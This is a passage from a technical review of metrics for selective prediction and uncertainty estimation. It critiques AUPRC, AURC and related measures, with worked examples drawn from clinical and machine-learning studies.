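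Van Calster and colleagues are more critical of AUPRC in the final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They object that it has no clear interpretation and does not directly consider true negatives, the healthy patients whom the model correctly does not flag. This is a serious omission for a screening system, because much of the purpose of screening is to clear healthy patients.

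AUPRC can also mislead when researchers use it to measure error detection, with wrong predictions as the positives. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 pictures and turned its 300 least certain correct answers into errors. This made the model worse but raised its error-detection AUPRC from 0.43 to 0.92. Rescaling would not have revealed the problem, since the rescaled values are 0.41 and 0.91. The share of errors rose only from 4.7% to 7.7%, and most of the increase in AUPRC came from adding errors that were very easy to detect.

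### Predicting radiation pneumonitis

*Uncertainty quantification for improving radiomic-based models in radiation pneumonitis prediction* (Puttanawarut, Wabina and Sirirutbunkajorn, 2024) reports both measures at several levels of coverage. Radiation pneumonitis is an inflammation of the lungs that can follow radiotherapy to the chest. Of the 101 patients with oesophageal cancer in the study, 63 developed it, so ranking all the patients at random would give an AUPRC of 0.62. Fifty-eight of the 63 had grade 1, meaning mild symptoms or signs visible only on a scan, and five had grade 2. If only grade 2 had counted as positive, the random AUPRC for the same patients would have been 0.05.

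They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) on measurements of the radiation dose and of the lungs' texture in CT scans. They stated each model's certainty in five ways:

- the model's raw probability
- Platt scaling, which recalibrates the probability with a smooth curve
- isotonic regression, which recalibrates it with a rising staircase
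- the Venn–ABERS method, which fits one staircase as if the new patient were positive and another as if negative, then merges the two answers
- conformal prediction, which replaces the probability with a p-value based on how the patient's score compares with the training scores

A system retained a patient if this number was at least 0.8 for one of the two answers, or at least 0.9 in a stricter version. The researchers tested the models by leaving out one patient at a time, training on the other 100 and predicting the one left out. In the 2025 revision, they did this 100 times for each patient, each time training on a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is a random draw from the 100 training patients that can include the same patient more than once.

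Logistic regression with conformal prediction showed the most convincing gain, with AUROC rising from 0.68 on all patients to 0.75 at 36% coverage. The p-value in this method is the share of training patients whose scores are no higher than the new patient's, so a cutoff of 0.8 keeps roughly the top and bottom fifths of the ranking. Rejecting the middle in this way is usually the best way to raise AUROC.

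A fixed cutoff is a poor basis for comparing methods because the share of patients it retains varies widely between them. In the first version of the study, a cutoff of 0.8 retained 8% of patients when applied to logistic regression's raw probabilities and 55% after isotonic regression.

### Rising AUPRC, falling AUROC

The revised version also gives results without bootstrapping, in which each patient has a single prediction from each system. Three of the twenty combinations show how differently the two measures can behave:

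| Model and certainty | Patients retained | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, conformal | 101 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| | 37 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| | 24 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost, raw probability | 101 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| | 43 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| | 23 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Random forest, raw probability | 101 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | 21 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With XGBoost, AUPRC rose at each step even though AUROC fell almost to chance, most likely because positives made up a growing share of the retained patients. Puttanawarut and colleagues do not report that share, but with an AUROC of 0.51, the AUPRC should be close to it. About four in five of the 23 retained patients were therefore probably positive, compared with 62% of all patients.

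All four patients retained by the random forest must have been positive, because its AUROC was 0.00 and its AUPRC was 1. An AUROC of 0 would mean that every negative patient scored above every positive one, and an AUPRC of 1 would mean the opposite, so both can appear together only if there were no negative patients. AUROC is undefined without negative patients, so the 0.00 must be a placeholder. The AUPRC doesn't measure ranking here, because any ordering of four positive patients would give an AUPRC of 1. The random forest with conformal prediction had the same two values on six patients.

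The share of positives could also fall. With logistic regression's raw probabilities, three patients remained at the 0.9 cutoff, and the AUROC was 0 and the AUPRC 0.17. These values fit one positive patient ranked below two negative ones, if the researchers calculated the area by joining points on the precision–recall curve with straight lines. Average precision, the method described in the introduction, would have given 0.33.

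Joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate AUPRC when many patients have the same predicted probability. Average precision avoids this problem. If all 101 patients had the same probability, average precision would be 0.62, but the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.62 at full recall would be 0.81. This may explain why, in the first version of the study, isotonic regression raised the random forest's AUPRC on all patients from 0.72 to 0.81 while its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.66. Isotonic regression hardly changes the order of patients, but it gives many of them the same probability.

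### Five or six patients

Some of the study's most striking values come from very small retained sets. Averaged over the bootstraps, the uncalibrated random forest had an AUPRC of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.45 at 5% coverage, which is about five patients. Suppose that four of the five were positive. The only thing left to vary is the position of the one negative patient:

| Rank of the negative patient | AUROC | Average precision |
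|---|---|---|
| 1st (highest score) | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5th | 1 | 1 |

When four of five patients are positive, the worst ordering has an average precision of 0.68. A random ordering averages 0.86, which is higher than the share of positives, 0.80, because the share is an accurate baseline only in large samples. An AUPRC of 0.81 on five patients is therefore not evidence of a good ranking. The AUROC of 0.45 may also be unreliable, because it is too low if the average includes zeros from bootstraps in which all retained patients were positive.

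The researchers highlight an AUPRC of 0.82 at 6% coverage, or about six patients. A random ordering of six patients has an average AUPRC below 0.82 if four are positive and above it if five are. This is true whether the area is calculated as average precision or by joining the points on the curve with straight lines. One patient's diagnosis could therefore decide whether the result looks better or worse than chance.

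Small sets also give unstable results. In the first version of the study, the uncalibrated random forest had an AUROC of 1 on the three patients it retained at the 0.9 cutoff. A designer should count the retained positives and negatives before calculating either measure, and treat the result as uninformative if either group has only a handful of cases.

### What the bootstraps leave out

The standard errors in the revised version may give a false sense of precision. They describe how much the results vary across the 100 bootstraps, which change only the training patients, while the test set is always the same 101 people. They therefore show how sensitive the results are to the training sample, but not how much the results might differ for another 101 patients. The standard error of an average also shrinks as the number of bootstraps grows, so running 10,000 instead of 100 would cut it to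 a tenth without adding any patients.

Researchers can estimate the missing uncertainty by resampling the test patients. Van Calster and colleagues did this 1,000 times with 894 women who had ovarian tumours and found a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.93 around an AUROC of 0.91. Intervals are much wider in small studies. *Personalized diagnosis of radiation pneumonitis in breast cancer patients based on radiomics* tested a random forest on 29 patients, and its AUROC of 0.69 had an interval of 0.48 to 0.89.

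Logistic regression with conformal prediction had an AUROC of 0.75 on 36 patients. Assuming that 62% of them were positive, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 around that value. The gain of 0.07 is plausible but small compared with that margin.

### The researchers' explanation

Puttanawarut and colleagues argue that performance is best at low coverage because the most certain predictions are the most likely to be right. They suggest that the link between uncertainty and error weakens as coverage grows, because uncertainty scores don't capture some sources of error, such as systematic bias and kinds of patients missing from the training data. The uncertain predictions included at higher coverage also add noise, in their view.

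This explanation is reasonable, and the logistic regression result is consistent with it. They also cite an earlier study of head and neck cancer in which rejecting uncertain cases improved performance. But even if the link stays equally strong, AUROC can fall as coverage grows because the added patients are harder to rank. AUPRC also changes with the share of positives. Testing the explanation would require the local error rates, which they do not report.

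## Measuring how well uncertainty tracks error at each coverage

Puttanawarut and colleagues describe a weakening link between uncertainty and error, which could mean any of three things. Selective error may rise as the system retains more cases. The correlation between uncertainty and error may fall within the retained set. Or the local error rate may stop rising with uncertainty, so the least certain cases are no more error-prone than moderately uncertain ones.

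The local error rate is the first measure to check, because selective error rises with coverage even when the uncertainty score works perfectly, and the correlation between uncertainty and error depends heavily on which cases the system retains.

### Selective error

Sort the cases from most to least certain, and let r(c) be the local error rate at coverage c, meaning the error rate among the cases the system adds as coverage passes c. Selective error is the average of the local rates so far:

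R(c) = (1/c) ∫₀ᶜ r(t) dt

Its slope is

R′(c) = (r(c) − R(c)) / c

Selective error rises with coverage whenever the newly added cases have a higher error rate than the average of those already retained. If the uncertainty score is unrelated to error, newly added cases have the same error rate at every coverage, and the curve of selective error against coverage is flat. When the score is useful, the curve starts below the model's overall error rate and must rise at some point, because it equals that rate at full coverage.

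Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases, and we sort them by uncertainty into five groups of 200. The last column gives the correlation between group number and error among all the cases retained so far.

| Group | Coverage | Errors in group | Local error rate | Selective error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 20% | 4 | 2% | 2.0% | – |
| 2 | 40% | 12 | 6% | 4.0% | 0.10 |
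| 3 | 60% | 30 | 15% | 7.7% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 58 | 29% | 13.0% | 0.30 |
| 5 (least certain) | 100% | 60 | 30% | 16.4% | 0.30 |

Selective error rises at every increase in coverage, but the score barely distinguishes the last two groups. Rejecting group 4 instead of group 5 would raise selective error at 80% coverage only from 13.0% to 13.25%.

Selective error can rise even when the score ranks cases in the wrong order. If group 5 had only 40 errors, its local error rate would be 20%, below the 29% in group 4, but selective error would still rise from 13.0% to 14.4%.

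### Local error rates

Few papers report local error rates, but a reader can recover them from any risk–coverage curve. Between coverages c₁ and c₂,

local error rate = (c₂R(c₂) − c₁R(c₁)) / (c₂ − c₁)

For the last group in the table this gives (16.4 − 0.8 × 13.0) / 0.2, or 30%.

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, tested models that predict patients' outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. For one model, which predicts difficulty swallowing, removing the more uncertain half of the patients raised accuracy from 0.8 to over 0.9. This implies that its accuracy on the removed half was below about 0.7.

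They also plotted accuracy against certainty directly, in bins of at least 25 patients. Accuracy rose with certainty in all but five of the 36 combinations of model, method and uncertainty measure. Four of those five used test-time augmentation, which measures how much predictions vary across altered copies of a patient's data.

For a bin of 25 patients with 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly 16 percentage points either way. Bins this small can show that the local error rate differs between the most and least certain predictions, but not where it levels off. Two of the four models had only 85 test patients, enough for three bins.

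Even 200 cases per group may be too few. In the five-group example, the local error rate rises by one percentage point between the last two groups, with a 95% interval from −8 to +10 points. The data are therefore consistent with both a flat local error rate and one that is still rising. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power would take about 1,400 cases in each group.

A more efficient check is to calculate the error-detection AUROC within a window of cases with similar uncertainty scores. For adjacent groups in the table, counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.63 for groups 1 and 2, 0.62 for groups 2 and 3, 0.60 for groups 3 and 4, and 0.51 for groups 4 and 5. A designer who has the individual scores can also use the order within each group. A value near 0.5 at the uncertain end means that the score no longer separates correct predictions from errors there, either because of noise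 that no score could sort or because the score ranks poorly.

### Correlation within the retained set

In a well-calibrated model, uncertainty usually correlates least with error among the confident cases, even though the model performs best on them.

Take the idealized model from earlier, whose probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. At coverage c, the uncertainty scores of the retained cases run evenly from 0 to c/2, and a case with score u is wrong with probability u. Let e be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

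- the mean of u and the mean of e are both c/4
- the variance of u is c²/48
- the variance of e is (c/4)(1 − c/4)
- the covariance of u and e equals the variance of u, because the expected value of e at each score is u itself.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = √(c / (12 − 3c))

| Coverage | Selective error | Correlation | Error-detection AUROC, retained |
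|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The score is equally trustworthy at every coverage, since it always equals the true probability of error. The correlation grows with coverage only because the retained cases span a wider range of uncertainty. At 20% coverage, every retained case has an error probability between 0 and 0.1, so which ones are wrong is largely a matter of chance. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it affects the error-detection AUROC much less.

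A low correlation among confident cases is therefore no reason to distrust a score. The correlation should normally rise as coverage grows, because the accepted cases span a wider range of uncertainty, so a fall is a warning sign. In the five-group example with only 40 errors in the last group, the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

Puttanawarut and colleagues don't report this correlation at any coverage. A falling AUROC is not evidence that the correlation weakens, because in the idealized model the disease AUROC falls as coverage grows from 20% to 100%, while the correlation more than doubles.

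### A benchmark from the model's own scores

The same reasoning gives the correlation to expect from any calibrated model. If u is the estimated probability of error, and the retained cases have a mean score m and variance v,

expected correlation = √(v / (m(1 − m)))

At each coverage, a designer can compute this benchmark from the retained scores, without labels, and compare it with the correlation observed on labelled test cases.

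Some difference will be due to chance. We can estimate how much by simulating an error for each retained case with probability u, computing the correlation, and repeating this 1,000 times. Sampling error is large at low coverage. With 200 retained cases, the standard error is about 0.07, so an observed correlation of 0.13 is barely distinguishable from zero.

If the observed correlation is clearly below the benchmark, the score separates errors less well than its values imply. Poor calibration can produce this gap even when the score ranks cases well, so it is worth recalibrating the scores on separate labelled data and comparing again. Scores that are not probabilities, such as the variance across repeated runs, need this step anyway. To recalibrate, the designer estimates the error rate near each score value and uses that estimate as u.

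The benchmark can fall as coverage grows if many cases share the same high uncertainty. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of its cases an uncertainty score of 0.02 and the other half 0.5. The expected correlation is 0.60 at 60% coverage but 0.55 at full coverage. The scores still match the error rates, but they can't rank cases within the uncertain half.

*Matrix Factorization for Inferring Associations and Missing Links* (2025) tests models that fill in missing entries in a table of data. The correlation between uncertainty and error was generally high but declined when more than about 70% or 80% of the entries were hidden. The paper suggests that this happened because nearly all the test entries then had high uncertainty, which left little variation in uncertainty to correlate with error.

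Correlation also depends on the scale of the score. In the idealized model, replacing u with its logarithm lowers the correlation at full coverage from 0.33 to 0.29. The ranking of cases stays the same, so the error-detection AUROC does not change.

### Correlations caused by the mix of cases

Confidence can correlate with correctness even when a model cannot recognize its own mistakes. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision–language models, which answer questions about images, on brain scans from healthy volunteers and from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. The models reported whether each scan showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100.

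For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs among the volunteers and the patients. Gemma-4-12B, for example, was more confident when it answered "tumour" (about 0.97 on average) than when it answered "no tumour" (about 0.91). Every "tumour" answer is wrong among the volunteers, so the correlation there was −0.82. Among the patients, "tumour" answers were right more often than "no tumour" answers, so the same difference in confidence produced a positive correlation.

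Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect with a formula. Let q be the share of "tumour" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean confidence in "tumour" and "no tumour" answers, and PPV and NPV the shares of those answers that are right. Then

covariance = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + covariance within each answer

where the last term averages over the two answers, weighted by how often the model gives them. Only this term shows whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong with the same answer. For Gemma-4-12B it was probably close to zero, since its mean confidence was 0.969 on correct "tumour" answers and 0.970 on wrong ones.

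Calculating the correlation between uncertainty and error separately for each predicted class is a useful check. But even if the correlation within each class is weak, the most confident cases may still be accurate enough to be useful. By choosing the threshold after seeing the results, the researchers could keep Gemma-4-12B's predictions for 24.4% of the patients' scans with an error rate of at most 10%.

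Pooling answers from different models can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models to match three short texts to the age and gender of their writers. In the simplest version of the task, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Pooling their answers could produce a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy even if each model's confidence tracked its own errors.

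### Error-detection AUROC

The remaining measures summarize all coverages in one number. Error-detection AUROC depends only on how well the uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones, not on how many predictions are wrong.

Error-detection AUROC is therefore suitable for comparing two uncertainty scores on the same predictions, but not for comparing different models. The image classifier described earlier, to which Ding and colleagues added 300 errors, had a higher error-detection AUROC than the original (0.981 against 0.937), but it was no better at any coverage and was worse at high coverage.

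Ding and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears when two models are equally accurate and one is better throughout, because one model's ROC curve for error detection lies entirely above the other's exactly when its risk–coverage curve lies entirely below.

A single AUROC can also fail to show that the local error rate has flattened. The five groups in the first table have an error-detection AUROC of 0.73, although the uncertainty score barely distinguishes the last two. The idealized model has almost the same AUROC, 0.72, but its local error rate keeps rising to the end.

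### AURC and excess AURC

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average selective error over all coverages. For n test cases,

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where Rₖ is the error rate among the k most certain cases. Lower is better. For the six scans in the introduction, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, so the AURC is 0.186. A random ordering would average 0.333, the model's overall error rate.

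AURC depends on both how accurate a model's predictions are and how well its uncertainty ranks them. Ding and colleagues recommend it for comparing different models because it worsened from 0.438% to 0.605% when they added the 300 errors. But it does not show whether a model's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes or from detecting them better.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced excess AURC to isolate the ordering. It subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, in which every right prediction comes before every wrong one. For a model with error rate E and many test cases, the perfect ordering has

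AURC ≈ E + (1 − E) ln(1 − E)

Ding and colleagues object that excess AURC has the same problem as error-detection AUROC. Applying the formula to their figures confirms this, since excess AURC improves from 0.33% to 0.30% after the 300 errors are added.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) points out that excess AURC still depends heavily on the model's error rate. It divides excess AURC by the difference in AURC between a random ordering and a perfect one. The result, normalized AURC, is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. Normalized AURC also improves in the Ding experiment, from 0.071 to 0.041, so it is no better suited to choosing between models of different accuracy.

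Neither measure shows how much a score could improve, because a perfect ordering is usually impossible. The idealized model has an AURC of 0.125, while a perfect ordering would have 0.034. The model's normalized AURC of 0.42 looks mediocre, even though no other score based on the same information could do better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule at a given coverage accepts the cases with the lowest expected error, and this model's score already ranks cases by expected error. Closing the gap to a perfect ordering would require knowing in advance which uncertain predictions are wrong.

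### The weight of confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* for giving too much weight to confident errors. The system accepts a confident error at low coverage, where there are few other cases to dilute it, and the error still counts toward the selective error at every higher coverage.

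Their alternative is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. Generalized risk divides the number of retained errors by the number of all cases, including rejected ones, so it equals c · R(c). *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for the weight of each error in AURC, and the corresponding weight in AUGRC is simply 1 − c:

| Coverage at which the system first accepts the error | Weight in AURC, ln(1/c) | Weight in AUGRC, 1 − c |
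|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC weights an error among the most certain 1% of cases nearly seven times as heavily as one in the middle of the ranking, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

Among the six scans, the two errors are the third and sixth most certain predictions. If they were the fourth and fifth instead, accuracy, error-detection AUROC and AUGRC would stay the same, but AURC would improve from 0.186 to 0.164.

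AUGRC combines accuracy and error-detection AUROC in a simple way:

AUGRC = (1 − error-detection AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

For the six scans, both terms are 0.056, so AUGRC is 0.111. AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn predictions are either both wrong, or one wrong and one right with the wrong one more certain. Traub and colleagues describe it this way but leave out the half. Improving either accuracy or error-detection AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC. AUGRC also changes in the right direction in the Ding experiment, worsening from about 0.39% to 0.43%.

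On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, Traub and colleagues found that one system had a worse AURC than another even though it was more accurate and better at ordering its errors. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, caused the worse score, and these were on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three confidence scores on five of the datasets.

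Whether AURC's emphasis on low coverage is a flaw depends on how people will use the system. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) favors excess AURC because of this emphasis, although excess AURC and AUGRC ranked methods similarly in that study (rank correlation 0.91). The extra weight on confident errors suits a clinic that plans to automate only the clearest tenth of its cases, but if the clinic plans to retain 80%, much of AURC's weight falls on coverages it will never use. In either case, the selective error and local error rate near the planned coverage are more informative than any area-based metric.

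When every mistake counts equally, these areas also fail to reflect that some errors do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective error at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even though one system's confident mistakes are more harmful. AURC can even rank the less useful system higher. In screening, for example, one system's confident errors might be missed cancers while the other's are false alarms. Both AURC and AUGRC can account for this difference if the designer weights each error by its harm.

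### Calculating the areas

AURC needs a rule for tied scores, because otherwise it depends on the order in which the cases are stored. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orderings of the tied cases, which makes the result reproducible. But a threshold cannot split a tie, so the curve includes coverages the system cannot achieve. Most of the vision–language models tested on brain scans gave hundreds of images the same confidence, such as 0.90, which left few thresholds to choose from.

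Researchers often train a model five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the data for testing. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* warns that pooling all the held-out predictions can give an AURC appreciably different from the average of the five separate AURCs. Each of the paper's models has its own temperature scaling, so a confidence of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. The separate AURCs measure how well each model ranks its own cases, while the pooled AURC also depends on whether the models' scores are comparable.

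## Why the link weakens as more cases are accepted, and which scores help

Even on data that resemble the training data, an uncertainty score can stop separating right predictions from wrong ones. The outcomes of the uncertain cases may be nearly random, the model may be too simple for the task, or the score may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set can also make a score look better or worse than it is. Rabanser and Papernot consider these causes together by measuring how far a model falls short of a perfect ordering of its predictions.

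### The perfect-ordering bound

A perfect ordering puts every right prediction before every wrong one. If the model is right on a share a of all cases, a system with this ordering makes no mistakes until its coverage c reaches a. After that it can only add errors, so

best selective accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The gap at coverage c is this value minus the model's selective accuracy. The five-group model in the previous section got 836 of 1,000 cases right, so a perfect ordering would reach 100% selective accuracy at 80% coverage. The model reached 87%, a gap of 13 percentage points. At full coverage the gap is always zero, because the system rejects nothing, so the order doesn't matter. The area between the two curves is the excess AURC.

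Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms. Let η be the probability that a case is positive, given the model's input. Let q be the probability that the model's prediction is right, which is η if it predicts "positive" and 1 − η if it predicts "negative".

| Term | Definition at coverage c |
|---|---|
| Noise | average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the retained cases |
| Approximation | average of \|q − η\| over the retained cases |
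| Ranking | average q if the system retained the cases with the highest q, minus average q over the cases it does retain |
| Sampling | C·√(log(1/δ)/n) for n test cases, a constant C and confidence 1 − δ |

A fifth term covers incomplete training and distribution shift.

The sum is an upper bound on the gap and can be much larger. For example, in the idealized model with evenly spread, calibrated probabilities, the noise term is 25% at full coverage, where the gap is zero.

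The approximation term also appears to contain a mistake, which the appendix repeats. It should be zero for a classifier that always gives the more likely answer. But if such a classifier predicts "negative" for a case with η = 0.1, q is 0.9 and the term is 0.8.

The mistake can make the bound fail. Suppose every case is positive with probability 0.3 and the model calls all of them positive. It is right 30% of the time, so the gap at 30% coverage is 0.7. The noise term is 0.3, and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero, so their sum is smaller than the gap. Replacing η with max(η, 1 − η) in the approximation term solves both problems. The term is then zero for the ideal classifier and 0.4 in this example, which brings the sum to 0.7.

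With this correction, the noise and approximation terms add up to exactly the selective error. The gap is never larger than that error, so the bound would hold without a ranking term. A bad ordering already raises the first two terms by causing the wrong cases to be accepted, so the full sum includes its effect twice.

The proof in the appendix contains a more useful, exact split as an intermediate step:

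gap = (accuracy of a perfect ordering − accuracy when ordering by q) + ranking term

No uncertainty score can remove the part in parentheses without changing the model's predictions. A better score can recover only the ranking term.

### Outcomes close to a coin flip

When an outcome is close to a coin flip, nothing in the model's inputs indicates whether its prediction will be right. Take the calibrated model from the previous section, which gives half its cases an uncertainty score of 0.02 and the other half 0.5. The system adds easy cases up to 50% coverage, and after that it is wrong on half of the cases it adds, so the local error rate jumps once and then stays flat. No other score computed from the same inputs could separate correct predictions from errors in the second half, although new information, such as a sharper photograph, might.

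A designer can estimate this noise by asking two experts to label the same cases independently. If they disagree on a share d of the cases, the lowest error rate any model could reach against one expert's labels is between d/2 and d. For example, if two graders disagree on 40% of the least certain scans, even an ideal model's answers would differ from one grader's labels on 20% to 40% of those scans.

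Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of noise by blurring together two interlocking crescents of artificial data points. Selective accuracy fell as the blur increased. It also fell on pictures whose labels human annotators disagreed about.

They then tested Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Excess AURC was 0.107 on all questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A perfect ordering has an excess AURC of 0, and a random ordering has at most 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the model's accuracy. On the noisiest quarter, ordering questions by the model's confidence therefore gave at least 86% of the excess AURC of a random ordering.

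This result doesn't isolate noise, however. The researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter probably also includes questions that have a clear answer but are too hard for the model.

### Models that are too simple

A model that is too simple can be confidently wrong about cases that a better model would get right. Suppose both very high and very low values of a blood test indicate disease, but high values are much more common. A logistic regression can only predict a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls as the test value increases, so it fits a rising risk. Its most confident predictions of health are then for the patients with the lowest values, even though those values indicate disease.

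More capable models had smaller gaps on image classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Rabanser reports an excess AURC of 0.086 for a simple network with two convolutional layers, 0.033 for the deeper ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the larger WideResNet-50. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, the values were 0.176, 0.030 and 0.026.

Excess AURC also depends on accuracy, which Rabanser and Papernot report for the Gemma models. Dividing excess AURC by −a ln a gives the normalized AURC, which isolates the ranking better:

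| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence score was only about as good at ranking them as the smaller model's. Greater capacity reduced the gap here by improving the predictions.

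### Cases in the wrong order

The score may rank predictions badly even when they are as good as they can be. In the version of the five-group example with only 40 errors in the last group, the system makes 104 errors on the 800 cases it keeps at 80% coverage. Swapping the last two groups would reduce this to 86, so the ranking term is 2.25 percentage points.

Training a second model to predict the first one's errors can help find such mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own uncertainty score does, that score leaves out useful information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training pictures and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the ResNet's errors from its internal features.

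On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over the highest class probability grew considerably as the ResNet trained. It grew little when the main model was an ensemble of five networks or used self-adaptive training, which gradually corrects uncertain training labels using the model's own predictions and adds an "abstain" class. On the car photographs, the small network's advantage was small only with the ensemble.

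Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a selective classifier is effectively optimal when the second model has no advantage. This conclusion is too strong because their plots show the change in the advantage since the first round of training, not the advantage itself. They also measure the advantage by squared error, which a second model can reduce by correcting calibration alone. Comparing the error-detection AUROC of the two scores on fresh cases would test the ordering more directly.

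### Too few test cases

A small test set can hide the link between uncertainty and error, or make one seem to exist when it doesn't, but it does not weaken the link itself. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The term uses the size of the whole test set, although selective error is calculated only from the retained cases. The term is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which for a test set of 1,000 gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points at 100% coverage and 14 points at 10% coverage, where only 100 cases are retained. Chance therefore distorts the curve most at low coverage, whereas noise in the outcomes distorts it most at high coverage.

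### Recalibration and reordering

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference between calibration and ranking with two imaginary models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which predictions to reject. Model B is right 40% of the time and has a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 avoids all the wrong ones.

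Recalibrating a model's probability of error cannot improve its ranking if the recalibration is strictly increasing. Let u be the estimated probability of error and f the recalibration. Then

u ≤ τ exactly when f(u) ≤ f(τ)

At a given coverage, recalibration changes only the value of the threshold. The system retains the same cases, so the selective error stays the same.

The function f has to be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression and histogram binning both create ties. Histogram binning replaces each score with the average for its bin, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it because the system then has to choose among tied cases at random.

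The argument also applies only to the probability of error. Recalibrating the probability of disease can change which cases look uncertain, because it changes which cases have a probability near 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 from every probability had this effect in the introduction.

Temperature scaling never reorders cases when there are only two classes, but with three or more it can. It divides the model's raw class scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If dⱼ is the distance from the top class score down to that of class j, the highest class probability is

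1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

where the sum covers all classes except the top one. With two classes the sum has a single term, so the case with the larger distance always has the higher confidence. With three classes the order can depend on T, as in an example from Rabanser and Papernot:

| Case | Distances to the other two classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
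| Second | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The second case has one close rival and one distant one. Raising the temperature gives distant rivals more weight, but this lowers confidence less in the second case than in the first, where both rivals gain weight.

Such swaps can happen more often than Rabanser and Papernot suggest. They argue that swaps are very rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. In this example, however, the order changes at about T = 1.7 and stays reversed at every higher temperature, so any pair that crosses between 1 and the fitted temperature will change places.

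In their experiments, though, the effect was tiny. These are the results Rabanser gives for CIFAR-100, with excess AURC first and calibration error second:

| Score | Simple network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
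| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

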